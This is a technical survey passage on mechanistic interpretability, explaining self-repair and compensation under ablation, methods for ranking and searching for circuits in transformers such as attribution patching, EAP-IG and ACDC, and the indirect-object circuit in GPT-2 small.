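Measuring accuracy can create an even sharper interaction than measuring probability. If the logit difference is 3 and two components contribute 2 each, ablating either one leaves a difference of 1, so the model still picks the right name and accuracy doesn't drop. Ablating both leaves −1, so the model picks the wrong name and accuracy on that prompt falls from 1 to 0. Logits can have the same problem, since some models, such as Gemma 2, pass them through a function that caps large values.

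### Components that oppose an earlier signal

Some components counteract what earlier components have written. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a component that adds x to a logit and a later one that reads this and subtracts 0.7x, for a net effect of 0.3x. If an experimenter ablates the first component, the second has nothing to cancel, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, although the first component's direct effect was x. In the linear formula this is a gain of −0.7, and the two components have an interaction of +0.7x.

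A well-studied case is copy suppression, in which an attention head attends to an earlier occurrence of a token that previous layers favour and lowers that token's logit. McDougall and colleagues identified this behaviour in layer 10, head 7 (L10H7) of GPT-2 small. Ablating the heads that promote the token also reduces the suppression, so the measured effect understates the importance of those heads.

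*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) tracks the process in Pythia-410M by removing ten retrieval heads, which copy information from the prompt, one after another. Copy suppression weakened with each removal and had almost disappeared by the tenth, while the net contribution of a separate set of backup heads grew. The loss of suppression therefore offset part of the effect of early removals, but by the end there was little suppression left to lose.

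### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic measurements of such compensation in *The Hydra Effect*. They used a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual-recall prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played.

For each attention and MLP layer, they measured two effects on the logit of the model's preferred token. They calculated the direct effect by multiplying the layer's output by the model's final matrix, with the normalisation factor held fixed. They measured the total effect by ablating the layer, replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts. They expected ablation to reduce the logit by at least as much as the direct effect, since it can also disrupt later layers. On most prompts and at most layers, it reduced the logit by less.

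To find out why, they ablated one layer at a time and recalculated the direct effect of every later layer. In one case, ablating attention layer 18 increased the contribution of attention layer 20. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when old ones were cut off. They also found that late MLP layers lowered the preferred token's logit less after the ablation than before it.

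The total compensation was close to a linear function of the ablated layer's direct effect. The fit was best at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance. At middle layers, the responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so ablating a layer that directly contributed 1 point would lower the logit by only about 0.3.

The name fits the results for earlier layers better, where other attention layers supplied much of the compensation. At layer 23, where the linear fit was best, almost all of the compensation came from MLP layers whose opposing effect shrank. A model can therefore compensate for most of the effect of a removal without any component taking over the removed component's function.

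The study also ruled out dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, as a necessary cause. Wang and colleagues had suggested that dropout caused the backup heads in GPT-2 small, but the Chinchilla model was trained without it. The study's main limitation was that it ablated whole attention layers. Each layer contains many heads, so removing a layer is a large disturbance, and the measurements could not show which heads or neurons responded.

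### Self-repair, head by head

Rushing and Nanda repeated the test on single attention heads and on ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They defined self-repair as the part of a head's lost direct effect that doesn't show up in the logit:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the difference of 0.3 is self-repair. This was measured for every head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of the model's training data, and similar tests were run on several other models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete.

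Repair also varied unpredictably between tokens. For the same head, it could be close to zero on one token and exceed the head's direct effect on another, in which case ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. An average drop can therefore poorly describe what happens on any one prompt.

Rushing and Nanda then divided self-repair into changes in later heads, changes in later MLP layers and a remainder due to normalisation. The normalisation part averaged around 30% of a head's direct effect across many layers. In their summary, they describe 30% as a possible share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If self-repair restored half of a head's direct effect, a normalisation part equal to 30% of the direct effect would be 60% of the repair. They also clipped each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 before averaging, which removes negative values and can produce a positive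 average from noise alone. They treat the figure as a sign that normalisation matters, not as a precise estimate.

In the MLP layers, a few neurons accounted for much of the repair. When one late head in Llama-7B was ablated, the single most responsive of the final layer's 11,008 neurons offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Many such neurons had been counteracting the head and stopped when it was removed. But the neurons responsible varied with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably had no single, simple explanation.

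They offered a speculative explanation for part of it, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a draft answer and each layer corrects some of its remaining errors, so a later head may make a correction that an ablated head would have made. One piece of evidence came from adding a head's own output to the stream it reads. Some heads then wrote less, in proportion to the amount added, as if the correction had already been made. Others wrote more, which the hypothesis doesn't explain.

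### Compensation as a fixed opposing gain

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that one mechanism does explain self-repair. It claims that the compensating components already oppose the signal in the intact model, and that ablation merely releases them.

Complete removal compares only two states, so it cannot test this claim. Ahmad and colleagues instead varied the signal gradually. They asked four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether simple statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed in a single fact. In each model they found one or two neurons, the "core", that carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the model's true-or-false verdict. They scored the verdict with raw logits because a softmax would make each effect depend on the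 rest of the vocabulary.

They then moved the core's activation along the line between its values on the two paired statements. The position on this line is the dose, λ. At λ = 1 the core has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has the value from the opposite statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway and carries no information about which statement is present. For each later unit they measured its contribution to the correct verdict, E, and fitted a straight line:

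E(λ) = own + γλ

"Own" is what the unit contributes when the core carries no information, and γ is its gain on the core's signal. A unit with negative γ is a counterweight, and one with positive γ is a relay.

For one neuron in the Mistral model, the own contribution is −0.393 and γ is −0.398. The line gives a total contribution of −0.79 in the intact model, −0.39 at the midpoint and about 0 when the core's signal is reversed. Ablating the core by setting it to its midpoint would therefore raise the neuron's contribution by 0.40. The neuron might then be labeled a backup, even though its contribution would still count against the correct verdict.

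Of the 81 later units that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a gain reliably different from zero. This slope test identifies units that respond to the core, but it doesn't establish that the response is linear. To check linearity, they fitted a line for each unit at λ = 1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict new measurements at λ = ½ and −½. The held-out R² ranged from 0.65 in Mistral to 0.91 in Llama.

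These predictions show that the response is smooth and roughly linear within the natural range of activations. Interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted the new points better than a straight line did, and a quadratic curve did better still. Beyond a full reversal, the responses flattened and the line no longer fit. The argument for counterweights still holds, because it requires only that the response start as soon as the signal weakens.

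Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation could explain at most 4.5% of the compensation in one prominent neuron from each of three models, which looks very different from Rushing and Nanda's estimate of about 30%. Rescaling cannot change a contribution's sign, and the Gemma neuron went from −1.42 to +0.47 on true statements when they reversed the core's signal. But reversing the signal doesn't shorten the stream as deletion tends to, and they accept that normalisation may matter more when a component is deleted. Their result therefore doesn't refute the earlier estimate.

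The account also passed a test outside the true-or-false task. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten later heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The copy-suppression head L10H7 had the largest gain in magnitude, −0.886, seven times the next largest. Across the ten heads, the size of the gain correlated at 0.82 with how closely the head's query weights, which help determine where it attends, aligned with what the core writes. The heads' response therefore probably passes through a softmax, so the architecture does not guarantee the near-linearity observed over this limited range.

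The main experiments cover only one task and one token position. Ahmad and colleagues also chose units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is weak evidence about transformers in general. They state that their results don't rule out a component that is inactive in the intact model and becomes active only after an ablation.

### Telling a backup from a counterweight

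When one component is removed, a later component that switches on can look identical to one that is released from suppression, if the experimenter compares only the intact model with a complete ablation. Suppose component A normally supplies a signal of 1, and there are three possible later components. The first is a pure counterweight, which outputs −0.7 times A's signal. The second does the same but also adds 0.7 from other sources. The third is a true backup, which contributes 0.7 only when A's signal is nearly gone.

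| A's signal | Pure counterweight | Counterweight with its own 0.7 | Backup that switches on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | −1.4 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Normal | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Halved | −0.35 | +0.35 | 0 |
| Removed | 0 | +0.7 | +0.7 |

All three contributions rise by 0.7 when A is removed. Gong and colleagues' conditional co-ablation ranks components by how much their ablation effect grows after such a removal, so it would score all three equally. The pure counterweight can be identified by its starting level, which is below zero. The other two both start at 0 and end at 0.7, so only an intermediate or increased signal separates them.

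Halving the signal is the safer test because it keeps activations closer to values that the model normally produces. A counterweight responds as soon as the signal falls, whereas a backup with a threshold responds only after it falls far enough. Doubling the signal should make a counterweight oppose it more strongly and leave a backup inactive. Ahmad and colleagues tested reductions in the core's signal but did not raise it above its normal level. The gradual responses suggest that most of the units they examined are counterweights.

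A further test is to cut one path instead of ablating the whole component. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* compares full ablation of the retrieval heads in Pythia-410M with removing only their direct contribution to the inputs of selected later heads. The copy-suppression heads contributed more after the cut, as expected if they counteract the input that was removed. The backup heads contributed more after full ablation, but the same amount or slightly less after the cut.

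The backup heads therefore don't simply counterbalance what they read directly from the retrieval heads, but they could still counterbalance something that passes through an intermediate component. Ahmad and colleagues found such a case in GPT-2 small. The response of head L11H10 was nonlinear until they also controlled L10H7, which lay on the path between the core and L11H10. The response then became nearly linear.

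Compensation could also be a general reaction to any large disturbance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tests this in a vision model that combines attention with another type of layer. The controls were disturbances with the same size and position as the one caused by ablating a block, but unrelated to what the block computes. Compensation depended on the block's content and not on the size of the disturbance. This is evidence against a general reaction, but it doesn't show whether backups or counterweights are responsible, because we would expect the same result from either.

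### How the replacement value changes the drop

The dose also shows why zero, mean and resample ablation give different drops for the same component. Let v be the replacement value, m the midpoint between the core's activations on the paired statements, and Δ its activation on the other statement minus that on the current one. Then the replacement sets the dose to:

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. It adds 3λ to the score for the correct answer, and a counterweight subtracts λ, leaving 2λ. When intact, the two units contribute 2 to the score on both statements, so the drop is 2 − 2λ.

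| Replacement | Value | Drop on the true statement | Drop on the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 6 | −2 |
| Mean over both statements | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Value from the paired statement | 1 or 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Value from a random statement | 1 or 3 | 0 or 4 | 0 or 4 |

Mean ablation removes the core's information. Resampling from the paired statement replaces it with the opposite information, which doubles the drop. Random resampling has the same effect if the donor is from the opposite class, and no effect if it is from the same class. Zero ablation pushes the model hard towards "false" because zero lies outside the neuron's usual range, on the "false" side. This greatly harms performance on the true statement and improves it on the false one.

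How much the counterweight appears to compensate also depends on the ablation method. On the true statement, its contribution rises by 1 point under mean ablation, 2 under paired resampling and 3 under zero ablation, although its gain is the same each time. In a real model, the zero-ablation figures would probably be smaller, because responses flatten outside the natural range.

Mean ablation isn't always neutral either. If a component's activations on two paired prompts are nearly the same, a mean even slightly away from their midpoint is a large dose. Ahmad and colleagues calculated the doses for mean ablation of two important heads in GPT-2 small. The typical dose was close to zero for both heads, but doses fell outside the natural range on 8% of prompt pairs for one head and 40% for the other.

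Zero ablation also disturbs normalisation. Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had contributed positively to it. No attention or MLP layer follows that head, so only normalisation could have caused the increase. They recommend avoiding zero ablation, or holding the normalisation factor fixed while ablating.

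## Choosing components by their individual effects

After choosing the prompts, the score and the type of ablation, researchers need a procedure for turning measured effects into a circuit. They call several procedures "greedy". Some measure every component once in the intact model and keep those with the largest effects, while others add or remove one component at a time and measure again after each change.

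The procedures can return different circuits even for the six-component model. In that model, A and B are redundant with each other, C and D work only together, E lowers the score by 1 and F raises it by 1. The best three-component circuit, which scores the full 8, consists of C, D and either A or B.

### Early head pruning

Ranking components predates circuit research on transformers. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) wanted to make models smaller and faster by deleting attention heads. They zeroed the 96 self-attention heads in a translation model's encoder one at a time and measured the change in BLEU, a score for translation quality. Only 8 heads changed the score by a statistically significant amount when removed, and for 4 of those the score rose.

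Most of the 96 heads were unnecessary only as long as the others remained. The published changes from deleting each head alone add up to about +2.6 BLEU, so an additive model predicts that deleting all of them would improve on the intact score of 36. But deleting about 80% of them lowered the score to around 30.

To choose which heads to delete across the whole model, Michel and colleagues ranked them once by a gradient score, the average size of the change in loss when a head's strength changes slightly. They could delete about 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% in BERT, a language model, before performance fell sharply. Ranking heads by how much performance dropped when each was removed alone gave worse results. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) reports a similar advantage for another attribution score over the drop in accuracy from removing each head alone.

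These comparisons don't show that a gradient is better than an exact ablation measured on the same quantity. The single-head ablations measured the drop in BLEU or accuracy, which can stay the same while the model's confidence changes, whereas the gradient score used the loss. The gradient score also took the absolute value on each example before averaging, so a head that helped on some examples and hurt on others still received a high score.

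### One-shot ranking by exact ablation

The simplest procedure measures every component's single drop by noising, sorts the components by their drops and keeps the top k. With n components, this takes n + 2 forward passes per pair of prompts, one for each ablation and one for each of the two unaltered prompts. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small therefore require 146 passes. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in the same model, which would require 32,493 passes.

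In the six-component model, the three components with the largest drops when removed alone are C, D and F, which together score 5. A and B tie for fourth, and adding either one raises the score to 9. The ranking reaches A and B this early only because the model has no irrelevant components. In a real network, they would be among hundreds of components with drops near zero.

### Estimating all the drops from one gradient

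Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, replaces the n ablation runs with a linear estimate. Let a be a component's output on the original prompt, a′ its output on the counterfactual prompt, and ∂Y/∂a the derivative of the score with respect to that output in the intact run. Then:

estimated drop = (a − a′)ᵀ ∂Y/∂a

One backward pass computes the derivative for every component, so the whole procedure takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that Michel and colleagues' score, once adapted to counterfactual activations, is the same quantity apart from the absolute value.

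Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the estimate to edges and called the method edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from u to v, the score is the change in u's output multiplied by the derivative with respect to v's input. All edges into v share that derivative, so one backward pass is still enough. The method then keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores.

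The estimate assumes that the score keeps changing at the same rate all the way to the counterfactual value, which is not true of softmax attention. In the earlier example of a head that divides its attention between "Mary" and "John", ablating one component lowers the score by 0.18 when the head is nearly saturated, but the gradient estimate is only 0.03. When the head splits its attention equally, the drop is 1.81 and the estimate is 3.00.

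Syed and colleagues checked the estimates against exact ablation in a small model that completes Python documentation. The two sets of scores had an R² of only 0.27, and the estimates tended to be about twice as large as the real effects. The method also fails completely if the score is the KL divergence, which measures how much the output probability distribution differs from the intact model's. This divergence is at its minimum of zero in the intact model, so every derivative there is zero.

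Applying the method to the six-component model means letting each component's strength (a for A, b for B, and so on) vary from 0 to 1. A and B together contribute 4 × min(1, a + b), and C and D contribute 4cd. At full strength, slightly weakening A changes nothing, while slightly weakening C lowers the score at a rate of 4 per unit of strength. The estimates equal the exact drops, so the top three are again C, D and F. Conmy and colleagues built a similar case in a one-layer transformer with two redundant heads, and the gradient ranking found neither.

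### Averaging gradients along a path

Hanna and colleagues addressed the problem of flat gradients with EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). They blend the embeddings of the two prompts, moving from the counterfactual to the original in m equal steps, and compute the gradient at each step. An edge's score is the change in the sender's output multiplied by the average of these gradients. With their choice of m = 5, this takes six forward passes and five backward passes, because the last step is the original prompt. With m = 1, EAP-IG is identical to EAP.

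Suppose blending the prompts of the six-component model sets every component's strength to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and then 1. A's derivative is 4 at the first two steps, where a + b is below 1, and 0 afterwards, so it averages 1.6. C's derivative is 4 times D's strength, so it averages 2.4.

| Component | Exact single drop | Gradient in the intact model | Gradient averaged over five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
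| A, and likewise B | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| C, and likewise D | 4 | 4 | 2.4 |
| E | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The top three by the averaged gradient are C, D and either A or B, which score 8. A now gets credit because the blended runs weaken B at the same time. The averaged gradient therefore estimates A's single drop poorly, but it is more useful for choosing a set.

Something similar may happen in real models. In GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits on six tasks, even though EAP-IG's ranking of all the edges agreed less well with exact ablation than EAP's did. They attribute EAP-IG's success to better agreement on the top 50 or so edges. Another possible reason, based on the six-component model, is that blended prompts partly disable the backups, but the experiments don't separate the two explanations. EAP-IG also isn't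 always better than exact ablation, which gave clearly more faithful circuits on the Mary and John task when the score was the logit difference.

Hanna and colleagues also tried averaging only two gradients, one on the original prompt and one on the counterfactual, without blending the two. EAP-IG beat this simpler method on only one of the six tasks. The gradient on the original prompt approximates noising and the gradient on the counterfactual approximates denoising, so their average can reflect both dependence and redundancy. In the six-component model, the average is 2 for each of A, B, C and D.

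### Backward search

A one-shot ranking doesn't update A's score after B has gone. Backward search does, because it starts with the whole network and tests each removal in a model that lacks everything removed so far. Conmy and colleagues automated this for edges in a method called Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC):

1. Start with all the edges, and order the components from the output back to the input.
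2. At each component, temporarily remove one incoming edge by giving it its counterfactual value.
3. If the KL divergence from the full model's output rises by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise put it back.
4. Test the component's other incoming edges in the same way, then move on to the next component.

ACDC tests each edge only once, so the number of forward passes grows in proportion to the number of edges, and roughly with the square of the number of components. Syed and colleagues overstate this growth when they describe ACDC's computation as exponential in the number of components. A large model still requires many passes. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, count 3.88 million edges in CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model that writes code.

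Suppose the search visits the six components in alphabetical order and drops any whose removal lowers the score by less than 2 points. It drops A, which does not change the score. Removing B would now lower it by 4 points, so the search keeps B, and it keeps C and D for the same reason. It then drops E and F, which leaves B, C and D and a score of 8. If the search visits the components in reverse order, it drops B and keeps A. ACDC did the same in Conmy and colleagues' one-layer transformer, removing whichever redundant head it visited first and keeping the other.

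In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the general pattern for components that combine like logic gates. They assume that the gate feeds the output directly. With noising, greedy search finds every input to an AND gate but only part of an OR gate, whereas gradient estimates miss the OR gate entirely. They also point out that a faithful circuit needs only one input from each OR gate, so dropping the other is an error only if the circuit is supposed to include backups.

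The order of removal can affect how many components a circuit contains, as well as which ones. Suppose the answer can be produced either by one component, X, or by a chain of three components, P, Q and R. If the search removes X first, it must keep the whole chain. If it removes P first, Q and R become useless and only X remains. Both circuits are faithful and neither has a removable component, but one is three times the size of the other. Conmy and colleagues normally tested later layers first and, within a layer, higher-numbered heads first. On one task they got better results by reversing the order of the heads, even though head numbers are arbitrary labels.

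ACDC captures some interactions between edges, because it measures each edge with the previously removed edges still absent. Bhaskar and colleagues' criticism that it fails to capture them is therefore only partly right. But ACDC tests each edge only once, so a later removal can't change an earlier decision. Damage can also accumulate, because ACDC applies the threshold τ to each removal separately, and hundreds of removals may each do damage slightly below τ.

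Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, avoided both problems with a coarser search over whole heads and MLP blocks. They studied how GPT-2 small continues lists of numerals, number words and months. Their search sweeps from the last layer to the first, removing each component if at least 80% of the original logit difference remains without it. It then sweeps from the first layer to the last, and keeps alternating until a sweep removes nothing. The first sweep needs 156 ablation runs per prompt, one for each of the 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, and each later sweep tests only the remaining components.

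The six-component model shows why a second sweep can help. Suppose the minimum score is 90% of 8, or 7.2, and the search starts with F. Removing F would leave a score of 7, so the search keeps it. The search then removes E, which raises the score to 9, and also removes B. The first sweep ends with A, C, D and F. On the second sweep, the search can remove F because doing so now leaves a score of 8.

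Lan and colleagues then measured each head's importance inside the resulting circuit, where the backups they had removed could no longer compensate. Ablating head 4 in layer 4 lowered performance by 33% on numerals, 34% on number words and 73% on months. These drops could be much larger than those from ablating the same head alone in the intact model.

A more thorough backward search measures the effect of ablating each remaining component before every removal, then removes the one whose loss does the least damage. In the six-component model, it would remove E, then A or B, then F, leaving the best three-component circuit. Ordering all n components takes n(n + 1)/2 ablation runs, which is practical for heads but not for edges.

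### Forward search

Forward search starts with everything ablated and restores components:

1. Restore each component alone and measure the gain in score.
2. Keep the component with the largest gain.
3. Measure the remaining components again with that one present, and add the best of them.
4. Stop when no addition helps or the circuit is large enough.

Choosing k of n components by adding them one at a time takes about k × n forward passes when k is much smaller than n. In the six-component model, the search first adds A or B, which adds 4 points, and then F, which adds 1. It stops at 5 because neither C nor D adds anything alone. Getting past 5 would require testing pairs, and GPT-2 small's edges form about 528 million pairs.

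A version that takes less compute uses a one-shot ranking to decide the order of the tests. In *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025), the search goes down a list of heads ranked by absolute effect and adds each one that improves the circuit built so far. It stops when further heads no longer improve the circuit meaningfully. In the six-component model, the exact single drops would correctly put C and D at the top of the list, but this search would reject both because neither helps without the other. It would also end at 5.

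### When greedy selection has a guarantee

Forward search does well if returns diminish as the circuit grows. Let V(K) be the score of a circuit K minus the score of the fully ablated model. V is monotone if adding a component never lowers it. V is submodular if a component u never adds more to a larger circuit than to a smaller one inside it:

V(K ∪ {u}) − V(K) ≥ V(L ∪ {u}) − V(L), whenever K lies within L and u is outside L

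Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that if both conditions hold, forward search for k components reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the value of the best set of k. Suppose the current circuit falls short of the best one by g. Adding all k members of the best circuit would close this gap. Because returns diminish, their separate gains add up to at least g, so at least one member gains g/k or more. Each step therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the gap, and after k steps at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap remains, which is less than 1/e.

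Redundancy is compatible with the condition, since A adds 4 points to an empty circuit and nothing to one that already contains B. Serial dependence violates it, because C adds nothing to an empty circuit but 4 points once the circuit contains D. This dependence is why the forward search stalled. E violates the other condition, monotonicity, because adding it lowers the score.

The situation is reversed for a researcher who wants the set whose removal does the most damage. The same theorem then applies to the joint drop D(S), and greedy search adds components to the ablated set. Serial dependence satisfies the theorem's condition, because ablating C causes a drop of 4 points and ablating D afterwards adds nothing. Redundancy violates it, because ablating A has no effect until B has also been ablated. With three removals allowed, greedy search ablates C or D for a drop of 4 points and F for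 1 more, after which no single removal increases the drop. It stops at 5 points, although ablating A, B and C would cause a drop of 8.

V is submodular exactly when D is supermodular, the opposite property, so both searches have the guarantee only if the effects are additive. GPT-2 small contains both backups and chains of dependent heads, so neither search has the guarantee. Greedy search may still do well, but researchers have to test its results.

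Neither version of the theorem applies to one-shot ranking or to a search like ACDC, which looks for removals that have little effect. Even with diminishing returns, ranking components by the gain from restoring each one alone would put both A and B at the top, although restoring the second adds nothing once the first is restored.

### Signed and absolute scores

After measuring each component's effect, a researcher has to decide how to rank components that lower the model's score. A signed ranking puts them last, while a ranking by absolute size treats a component that lowers the score by 1 point the same as one that raises it by 1 point.

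In the six-component model, the four components with the largest absolute effects are C, D, E and F, which together score only 4. Ranking by signed effect replaces E with A or B, and the score is 9. With five components, the absolute ranking gives C, D, E, F and one of A and B, which score 8, the same as the intact model. The signed ranking gives A, B, C, D and F, which score 9.

Hanna and colleagues prefer absolute scores because a component that reduces performance is still part of how the model behaves. A signed ranking would leave such components out, producing a circuit that performs better but misdescribes the model. A search has the same bias if it selects components by performance. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* acknowledges that its search may omit heads that reduce the model's confidence. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC missed such heads on the Mary and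 John task when it used the logit difference, and that with KL divergence it recovered them only at very small thresholds.

Whether to use signed or absolute scores depends on what the circuit is for. The *MIB* benchmark uses signed scores for CPR, which measures performance, and absolute scores for CMD, which measures closeness to the full model. But absolute scores don't guarantee a closer match at every circuit size. With four components, the circuit chosen by absolute scores scores 4, much further from the full model's 8 than the 9 reached with signed scores, because it includes the harmful component before a useful one.

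### Building a better circuit from the same scores

Keeping only the top k edges can produce a circuit with gaps. A high-scoring edge is useless if no selected path connects it to both the input and the output, so researchers delete such edges before testing the circuit. Hanna and colleagues found that this deleted every edge in EAP's 100- and 200-edge circuits for subject-verb agreement.

They reduce the problem by building the circuit backward from the output. At each step, they consider the edges that lead into components already in the circuit, add the edge with the largest absolute score, and include the component at its other end. They call this greedy search. It uses the original scores throughout, so it needs no extra forward passes. Every component in the resulting circuit has a path to the output, though some may lack a path from the input.

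*Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) describes a search that also works backward from the output but selects connections by measured drops in accuracy. It blocks attention from one position to another over a progressively larger range of layers. If accuracy falls enough, the search keeps the connection and then examines what feeds into the source position. The paper claims only that the resulting circuit is sufficient, not that it is minimal or unique.

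Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept the EAP-IG scores and tried three improvements to the selection. The first was to resample the data ten times and keep only edges whose confidence interval lay entirely on one side of a threshold. They did this because 9.1% of the edges in GPT-2 small changed sign on the Mary and John task when they recalculated the scores on ten samples of prompts. Their formula for the interval divides the spread of the resampled scores by √10, which makes it about a third as wide as a standard bootstrap interval, so the filter is more lenient than one using a standard 95% interval.

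The second improvement combines signed and absolute rankings. It reserves a fixed share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores and fills the rest with the remaining edges whose scores are largest in absolute value. On validation data for the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, this nearly halved the CMD, from 0.041 to 0.022. The best share varied between models and tasks, so it needs tuning for each combination.

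The third replaces the step-by-step construction with integer linear programming, which finds the exact optimum of a linear objective with yes-or-no choices. The program selects at most k edges with the highest total score. It can include an edge only if both of its components are in the circuit, and every component in the circuit except the input and output must have at least one incoming and one outgoing edge.

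For the final test, Nikankin and colleagues combined integer programming with the reserved share for CMD, and with resampling for CPR. Each combination beat the step-by-step construction in four of six settings, mostly by small margins. For example, CMD on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small improved only from 0.0308 to 0.0294.

Integer programming found circuits with much higher total scores, but they were not much more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the scores differ from the edges' true importance and that better attribution would help. Non-additivity is another possible explanation, because the program maximises a sum of individual scores. In the six-component model, it would choose F over A even with perfect estimates of the drop from removing each component alone.

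### The case for rankings

The procedures differ widely in how many model runs they need. The table gives the number per pair of prompts in GPT-2 small, excluding any tests of the finished circuit.

| Procedure | 144 heads | 32,491 edges |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by exact ablation | 146 | 32,493 |
| Ranking by one gradient (attribution patching or EAP) | 2 forward, 1 backward | 2 forward, 1 backward |
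| Ranking by five averaged gradients (EAP-IG) | 6 forward, 5 backward | 6 forward, 5 backward |
| One backward sweep, as in ACDC | About 146 | About 32,500 |
| Forward search for 26 heads or 1,000 edges | About 3,400 | About 32 million |
| Backward search that measures all survivors before each removal | About 10,400 | About 528 million |

A gradient ranking is therefore often the only practical option for edges in a large model. It can also serve as a first filter. Syed and colleagues ran EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges, which recovered the known circuit for the Python documentation task better than EAP alone. But EAP may discard both members of a redundant pair, and ACDC cannot restore them.

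Rankings are also easy to reproduce, because they involve no random starting point and no training settings to choose. The same model, prompts and rule for ties always produce the same list. The list may still change with different prompts, as the unstable signs in GPT-2 small show. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of protein language models, checks for this by repeating the whole procedure on five random samples of the data.

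A third advantage is that one ranking gives a circuit of every size. Researchers can plot faithfulness against size without repeating the search, whereas ACDC needs a new run for each threshold. They can also look for the smallest circuit in the ranking that reaches a target faithfulness. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) describes doing this with a binary search, which halves the range of possible sizes at each test and so needs only about 15 tests for GPT-2 small's edges. *Induction Meets Biology* uses the same method to find circuits with 85% faithfulness.

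Binary search assumes that a larger circuit on the list is always at least as faithful as a smaller one, but interactions and harmful components can make this false. If the absolute ranking of the six components places F before E, the scores for circuits of one to six components are 0, 4, 5, 4, 8 and 8. With a target of 60%, or 4.8 points, the circuits of three and five components pass, but the circuit of four fails. A binary search that tests size four first would then search only larger circuits and miss the circuit of three.

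Even a correct search finds only the smallest circuit on that list. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) also ranks heads. It reports that 61 heads are needed to explain 90% of GPT-2's behaviour on a copying task, compared with 9 in a version trained to use sparse attention. Each number is an upper limit on the size of that model's smallest sufficient circuit. If the original model has more redundancy than the sparse one, ranking could overstate the size of its circuit by more, and part of the difference between 61 and 9 would come from the selection method.

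## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small as a test case

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a model must predict the indirect object of a sentence, such as "Mary" in "John gave a drink to Mary". The circuit for this task is a good test of circuit-discovery methods because Wang and colleagues traced it by hand and removed whole groups of heads as well as single ones. Its heads have known roles, so a researcher can see which roles a ranking of heads misses.

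### What the heads do

A model can solve the task by finding the names in the sentence, discarding any that appears twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues attribute this procedure to 26 heads in seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Role in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | L2H2, L4H11 | At "went", record that the preceding word was "John" |
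| Duplicate-token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | At the second "John", use the previous-token heads' record to find "went", and signal that "John" is repeated and where |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and steer later heads away from that name |
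| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | At the final "to", attend to a name and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Contribute little normally, and more once the name movers are gone |

Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output using path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen routes. To find heads that affect the answer directly, they replaced one head's output in the original run with its output on a prompt with three unrelated names. They held all other heads at their original outputs, so no later head could compensate. This identified the three name movers and the two negative name movers. They then found the S-inhibition heads by looking for heads that influence where the name movers attend, and continued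 in the same way back to the early layers.

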